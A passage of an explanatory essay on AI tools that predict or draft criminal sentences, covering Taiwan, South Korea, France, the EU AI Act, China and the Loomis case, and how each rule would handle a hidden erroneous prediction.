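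The Judicial Yuan has also built a tool for people who wonder why a drunk driver got "only a light penalty". PDIS's *Answering "why only a light penalty?" for drink-driving*, a Taiwanese government account, describes how its team used machine learning and about 50,000 judgments. Users enter factors such as alcohol level and vehicle type, then see a range of penalties and similar cases.

Professional judges have relied little on the first two systems, according to Lee, but ordinary citizens may rely much more on the third. Since January 2023, citizens have sat with professional judges in some criminal trials, and the Judicial Yuan built the AI version mainly for them. A citizen who has never sentenced anyone has little basis for questioning a single suggested number, while a distribution of past sentences at least shows that experienced judges disagreed.

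### A program that drafts the ruling

In 2023 the Judicial Yuan also planned to have a language model write rulings. Wu and Chung, in *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings*, reported that the Judicial Yuan had developed the program with Chunghwa Telecom, using the mT5 model and rulings from 1996 to 2021. Criminal court judges were handling almost 60 cases a month, about a quarter of them for drink-driving.

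The judge would specify whether the defendant was guilty, whether he had confessed and which law applied. The program would then write the whole ruling, including the facts, the reasons and a sentence based on precedent. The plan covered drink-driving and aiding fraud, which are usually simple cases with one charge.

In November 2023, the law firm Winkler Partners reported in *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting* that some legislators feared a "guilty judgement generator". Members of the public objected that the program would learn from old judgments, many of which were wrong. The Judicial Yuan replied that judges would still decide the facts and the outcome.

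That is a fair answer about guilt, which the judge enters before the program writes anything. It is less convincing about the sentence, because the judge would first see a number inside a finished ruling, with reasons attached. Accepting that number would be quicker than changing it, which would mean rewriting the reasons. The training data also ended before the 2022 increase in the maximum term for drink-driving, so it included no sentences under the new law.

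After the criticism, the Judicial Yuan postponed the trial from September to November 2023 and limited it to drink-driving cases in two district courts, Shilin and Tainan. It hoped to add drug offences and some civil cases later. No results from the trial seem to have appeared by late 2026, and there is no sign that the program has spread to other courts.

### South Korea's roadmap

In South Korea, AI for sentencing is still mostly a plan. The judiciary set up an AI committee in April 2025 to review its projects and roadmap, the Asia Business Daily reported. That August the committee recommended introducing AI gradually to support criminal trials and sentencing, according to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025). It said the technology must prove fair and reliable, and judges must keep the final review.

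South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025. Its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing recidivism, as Choi and Oh (2026) report in *Governing adjudication with AI*. If a court used both systems in one case, it could count the defendant's criminal record twice, once in the usual sentence and again in the risk score.

The courts have moved faster on other parts of their AI programme. In February 2026 the Supreme Court began piloting a generative AI system that helps judges find statutes and precedents, according to Financial News' *AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Judiciary Establishes AI Education Center* reported that a centre to teach judges how AI works and where it fails was due to open in May.

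### Guilt, provision, sentence

Choi and Oh reviewed the Korean research on judgment prediction and found two separate literatures, one legal and one technical. Neither included a study co-written by an engineer and a jurist, and no legal work had evaluated a Korean model. Their own article partly closes this gap, since Choi belongs to the Korean Bar Association and Oh works in management information systems.

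Because of this separation, engineers may build a model that predicts something no court decides, and lawyers may object to risks that a particular model doesn't pose. Choi and Oh's main example is the choice of what to predict. They propose that Korean datasets separate three stages: whether the defendant is guilty, which provision applies, and what the sentence is. Models built on CAIL2018 skip the first stage because that dataset has no acquittals.

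The probabilities of the stages multiply, as in TopJudge, but the first is now the probability of guilt. For example, a defendant might have a 70 per cent chance of conviction. If convicted, there is a 90 per cent chance that a certain provision applies, and under that provision a 60 per cent chance of six to twelve months in prison. The probability of that outcome is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 38 per cent. A model that assumes guilt would put it at 54 per cent and leave out the 30 per cent chance of going free, which matters a great deal to someone deciding how to plead. The stages also need different inputs, because guilt depends on disputed evidence, while a judge choosing a sentence has already settled the facts.

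Choi and Oh also want three legal principles to shape the system's design from the start, rather than be added later as safeguards. The culpability principle ties punishment to the offender's blame for the offence, so a designer might exclude inputs unrelated to blame. The principle of reason-giving would favour a model whose factors a judge can discuss in a judgment. To protect judicial independence, judges could enter a provisional sentence before seeing the software's output, and departures from that output would never be reported to their superiors.

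The culpability principle fits poorly with the roadmap's plan to assess recidivism, because blame for a past offence can hardly justify a longer sentence for what someone may do in future.

Before any court uses a model, Choi and Oh want controlled access to court data and simple, interpretable models to compare it with. They also recommend methods that show how much each input contributed. One of these, SHAP, averages an input's effect over every order in which one could add the inputs. Suppose a model predicts 3 months for a basic drink-driving case, 5 with an injury, 4 with an earlier conviction and 8 with both. The contributions are

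$$\text{injury: } \frac{(5-3)+(8-4)}{2} = 3, \qquad \text{conviction: } \frac{(4-3)+(8-5)}{2} = 2.$$

Together they account for the full 5 months above the basic case. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the case and fits a simple formula to the resulting predictions. Both methods describe the model, not the law, so the engineers need a lawyer on the team to decide whether an earlier conviction *should* add two months.

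Controlled access to data is already in dispute. The courts plan to prepare 7.24 million litigation records for the research system's AI to search and learn from. The iNews24 article *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (최, 2026) reports that the court administration did no separate privacy assessment because a 2022 review of its electronic litigation system had found no problems.

The same article reports that the Sentencing Commission had 6.578 billion won (roughly 4.5 million US dollars) for its AI sentencing project in 2026. By the end of September, it had spent none of the money and had not chosen a contractor. Kim Dong-a, the member of parliament who obtained the figures, criticised the courts for requesting billions of won more for 2027 while the 2026 money was unspent. But the delay means the Commission can still write Choi and Oh's constraints into the contract.

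## Rules that limit prediction in court: France, the European Union, China and the United States

South Korea is still planning its sentencing tool. France, the European Union, China and Wisconsin already have rules that could limit such a tool, though hardly any of these rules mention sentence prediction.

### What France forbids and what it leaves lawful

Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform law bans reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they work. This wording appears in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Commentators often describe the article as a ban on judicial analytics, but it only restricts the use of this identity data. Violations carry the Penal Code's penalties for data protection offences, which are up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

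A company may still train a model on thousands of French theft judgments and tell a lawyer that courts usually give eight months in prison in a case like the client's, but it may not say that the judge hearing the case usually gives eleven. Comparing the courts in Lyon and Lille also seems lawful, because a court's name doesn't normally identify a judge. But in a small town where one judge hears all the criminal cases, any figure for the court describes that judge. A careful developer would delete judges' names from the training text so that the model can't learn their individual habits.

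The French government expected predictive tools to exist. An answer to a parliamentary question, also published by the Assemblée nationale, discusses the ban alongside a 2018 report by the law professor Loïc Cadiet. Cadiet had recommended regulating "predictive" tools through transparency, light public supervision and certification, which would make little sense if France meant to ban them.

The main argument for the rule is that it protects judges from pressure. The developer pommedeterresautee, whose legal analytics site SupraLegem was mentioned by Cadiet's team, writes in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that the team feared scores for individual judges. Litigants could use such scores to look for a favourable court or to campaign against a judge. France's Constitutional Council accepted similar reasons when it upheld the article in March 2019. In criminal cases, the danger of litigants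 choosing a favourable court is small, because defendants can rarely choose their court. Campaigns against judges are a more serious danger, because angry people would know whom to blame if a ranking of lenient judges were published.

Cadiet's team also worried that people would think results depend on who decides rather than on the law. This argument is weaker, because evidence from the Second Circuit and elsewhere suggests that results often do depend on the judge. Judges' names stay in the published decisions, so anyone can read a judge's rulings one by one, but publishing that judge's average sentence could be a crime. In *Amendement n° CL721*, two MPs, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), had argued for keeping the names visible because hearings are public in principle and no European country hid its judges' names. Their amendment, which lapsed, would also have barred reuse of the names.

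The rule hinders developers fairly little. Judge-specific models can beat general ones, but the Beijing study found that the judge's identity explains only a small part of the differences in sentences. The rule hinders researchers and journalists more, because they can't test whether a few judges cause much of the disparity. It may not affect the courts' own administrators at all. In French law, "reuse" normally means using a document for a purpose other than the public task it was produced for, so an internal warning system like Jiangsu's could arguably fall outside the ban.

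According to a further written answer from the Assemblée nationale, another French rule bars courts from basing a decision about a person's conduct on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality. The rule would probably cover a program that scored a defendant's remorse, but not one that calculated a prison term from the value of a stolen scooter and a confession.

### The European Union: high-risk, with a long delay

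The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't ban sentence prediction, but it classes as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A system that predicts a particular defendant's prison term for a judge fits that description well. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the similar example of a system that finds comparable past cases and suggests text for the decision based on their outcomes.

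The Act exempts purely ancillary administrative tasks. The European Union's *Recital 61* (2024) gives examples such as anonymising judgments and helping staff communicate, and the draft guidelines add transcribing hearings and assigning cases by workload. But the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* notes that the exemption might not apply if the software also assessed whether a single judge or a panel should hear a case. A model that chose the procedure by forecasting the sentence could therefore be high-risk, even if it never recommended a sentence.

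A tool that checks a sentence the judge has already drafted is harder to classify. The Act exempts systems that only improve the result of completed human work, and the draft applies this to a program that points out factual questions the judgment has overlooked, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. A tool that tells the judge that 14 months is four months above the usual term would probably remain high-risk, because it prompts the judge to change the result. A developer might also try to use the Act's exemption for systems that detect departures from past decisions, provided they don't influence a completed assessment without proper human review. Neither exemption applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that weighs a defendant's job and marriage arguably does so.

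Tools for defendants and their lawyers fall outside this category. A lawyer can use a commercial predictor freely, but the Act does not guarantee its quality. Whether prosecutors' tools fall within the category may depend on the country. The draft cites rulings on European arrest warrants in which the EU's Court of Justice held that some German prosecutors' offices did not count as issuing judicial authorities, because the executive could influence their decisions. If the same test applies here, a prosecutor in such an office could use an unregulated tool to prepare a plea offer and pass the tool's prediction on to the judge.

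The table shows the main duties for a high-risk system, applied to one that predicts sentences.

| Duty | What it means for a sentence predictor |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The developer looks for possible harms, such as overestimates, and reduces them |
| Data quality | The training cases suit the place and the offence, and the developer checks them for bias |
| Documentation and logs | The developer records how the system works, and the system records its use |
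| Instructions | The court learns how accurate the system is and where it fails |
| Human oversight | A trained person can interpret, ignore or stop the system, and knows the risk of relying on it too much |
| Accuracy and security | The system performs at an appropriate level throughout its life |
| Impact assessment | The court considers the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system |
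| Notice | The court tells defendants that it uses the system |
| Explanation | A defendant can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

These duties don't yet apply to courts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the core duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If a court starts using a system before then, the court and the developer have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. A ministry that launched a sentence predictor in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements.

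The same amendments allow developers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if they can't detect and correct bias without it. They must protect the data strictly and delete it afterwards. Without this provision, a developer working from anonymised judgments might have no lawful way to find out whether the model predicts longer terms for a minority.

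### Why the ban on predicting crime does not apply

The AI Act bans using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. A system that flagged the scooter thief as a future burglar from his age, address and temperament alone would be illegal.

A sentence predictor forecasts the court's decision about an offence that has already led to a charge, so the ban doesn't apply to it. Even a version that used only the defendant's traits would not estimate whether anyone will commit a crime.

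The ban also doesn't cover every reoffending score. Entcheva and Mazilescu (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation of Judicial Cooperation*, list tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk rather than forbidden, as long as the tools don't rely solely on profiling. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is more wary of AI in criminal cases generally. In a non-binding ethical charter, its justice commission, CEPEJ, accepts that AI analysis of judgments may make civil and commercial decisions more predictable, but calls for the most extreme reservations in criminal matters.

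### China: assistance without a right to see it

China's main rule is a policy document, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under Article 5, AI may never decide a case in place of the judge, however advanced it becomes, and its results are for reference only. Users can decline to use AI or stop using it at any time, and whoever decides the case remains responsible for the decision.

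Other articles of the opinions say that biased data or models must not impair the fairness of a trial. Systems must come with an understandable explanation of what they can and can't do, and "relevant authoritative entities" must be able to examine, test and register them. These requirements resemble parts of the AI Act, but the opinions don't specify what a developer has to measure or publish.

The opinions also promote AI. They set targets for 2025 and 2030, and Article 10 supports software that warns when a judgment departs from the usual standards. A judge in Jiangsu may therefore reject a predicted sentence under Article 5 and then receive the kind of warning that Article 10 encourages.

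The opinions are weakest on enforcement. They contain no penalties for courts or developers and no procedure for complaints. They rely on ethics committees, compliance reviews, security assessments and the authority of higher courts over lower ones. The Supreme People's Court can issue judicial interpretations, which judges apply as law, but the opinions are not among them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found no dedicated legislation on AI in Chinese criminal proceedings as of August 2025.

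The opinions do not give defendants a right to know about a prediction, and Article 19 protects the developers' intellectual property. A defendant could still appeal against the sentence under ordinary criminal procedure, but would struggle to challenge the software's use without knowing that someone had used it. In March 2026 the Court's president, Zhang Jun, told the National People's Congress that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported. Lower courts will probably take that seriously, but it does not help defence lawyers find mistakes.

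### Loomis: a secret score in Wisconsin

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the risk assessment when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

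Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because he couldn't test their accuracy while the company kept its formula secret, because they described groups of offenders rather than him, and because they took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The vote was 7–0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

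The court held that a judge may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a score must include written warnings, for example that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities.

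Courts outside Wisconsin don't have to follow the ruling, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### How far Loomis reaches a predicted sentence

The ruling's most important limit may not apply to predicted sentences. The court barred the use of risk scores to set the length of a sentence because COMPAS addresses treatment and reoffending, whereas a sentence also serves purposes such as retribution and deterrence. That reason doesn't apply to a predicted sentence, which is based on past terms that judges chose with all these purposes in mind. But a predicted term is meant for setting the length of a sentence, so a defendant could argue that a court that distrusts secret scores for this use should distrust secret predictions too. The state could reply that the court objected to using a score designed for other purposes.

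The reasoning about sex applies poorly to tools that predict sentences. The court accepted that COMPAS could consider sex because men reoffend more often than women, and ignoring this would make the scores less accurate for both. If a sentence predictor becomes more accurate when given the defendant's sex, one likely reason is that courts have sentenced men and women differently for similar crimes, a difference the predictor would then repeat. Wisconsin recognises a right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender, so the accuracy argument the court accepted for COMPAS could count against a sentence predictor.

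*State v. Loomis* helps defendants most on access to the information used in sentencing. Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed its inputs, but he had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including how often the police had arrested him, so he could point out a wrong answer. The court distinguished his case from *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on confidential information that the defendant could not deny or explain. It also accepted an earlier Wisconsin ruling that applied the principle in *Gardner* to lesser penalties. A prediction that only the judge can see is much closer to *Gardner* than to *Loomis*.

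*Gardner* and *Loomis* leave the formula secret. This is a serious gap because a defendant can correct the number of arrests but can't show that the program gives them too much weight. The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect due process, and its criticism is persuasive on this point.

### Recommendations from UNESCO and Ontario

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) set out 15 principles, including human oversight, auditability and the chance to contest a result. They are not binding, but a country without its own rules could use them as a starting point.

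The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice*, published in October 2026, makes 29 recommendations to one Canadian province. According to the commission's *Project Overview*, they include legislation, standard risk assessments, a public register of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body. The commission also wants accused people and their lawyers to have meaningful access to justice in cases involving AI. Lawyers could learn from a public register that a court had a prediction tool, but not whether the court had used it in a particular client's case.

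### One hidden prediction under each rule

Suppose a tool predicts an 18-month prison term for a burglary and shows the prediction to the judge, but the defence can't see it. The tool has mistakenly counted an earlier conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. Without that conviction, the prediction would be 12 months. The judge has read in the file that the defendant has no convictions but doesn't know that the tool counted one.

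| Rule | What it would require | Could the defence find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| France, Article 33 | Nothing, if the tool doesn't use judges' identities | No |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Testing, logs, oversight, an impact assessment, notice and an explanation on request | Perhaps, after the sentence |
| China's opinions | A judge who is free to ignore the tool, and review by official bodies | No |
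| Loomis, if courts extended it to predictions | Disclosure of the figure and the inputs, and independent reasons for the sentence | Yes, before the sentence |
| UNESCO's guidelines | A way to contest the result | Yes, if a court adopted them and disclosed enough |
| Ontario's recommendations | Registration, a risk assessment and meaningful access for the defence | Yes, if "access" included the inputs |

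The AI Act imposes the most duties, but the defence might still not learn of the 18-month prediction. The court only has to inform the defendant that it uses such a system, and the instructions go to the court. The right to an explanation applies to decisions made on the basis of the system's output, so a judge who insists that the prediction was only background might dispute that the right applies.

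European defendants can also invoke the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, which generally includes the chance to comment on material put before the court to influence its decision. A predicted sentence seems to count as such material, though no ruling appears to have settled this. In Malaysia, the similar constitutional objection in the Denis case also went undecided, but the lawyer there knew what AICOS had recommended.

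### Is it enough that the judge decides?

China's opinions and the AI Act both require a human to make the final decision, and the Wisconsin court also left the sentence to the judge. This is valuable because a judge can consider something that was not in the model's data, such as an unusual motive, and because someone remains answerable for the result. In the Malaysian pilot, judges often departed from the recommendation, which suggests that judges can be free to disagree in practice.

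It would not have protected the man in the burglary case. Suppose the judge would have given 12 months alone but moves halfway towards the prediction and gives 15. The judge made the decision, was free to reject the tool and can honestly justify the sentence by the seriousness of the burglary. The man still serves three extra months because of somebody else's conviction. The judge would not have found the mistake by thinking carefully about the case, because it was in the program's inputs and not in the file.

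A judge's later assurance that risk scores didn't affect a sentence doesn't establish that they had no effect. In Loomis, the sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given them little or no weight. He may well have been right, but people affected by anchoring often don't notice it, so a judge who had moved from 12 months to 15 because of a score could sincerely say the same.

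Requiring judges to explain their use of a tool can encourage them not to mention it. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never referred to COMPAS. If the defence learns of a prediction only when the judge mentions it, leaving it out of the judgment makes an appeal less likely.

The European Commission's draft is the most realistic on this point, since it treats human oversight as one duty among several and doesn't let a developer avoid high-risk status by adding a human to the process. For the hidden burglary prediction, the most useful additions would be to have the judge record a provisional sentence before opening the tool, and to disclose the prediction and its inputs before the final sentence. The man's lawyer would then see the false conviction in time to challenge it. If the judge still moved from 12 months to 15, an appeal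 court would have both numbers and could ask what had changed besides the judge seeing the prediction.
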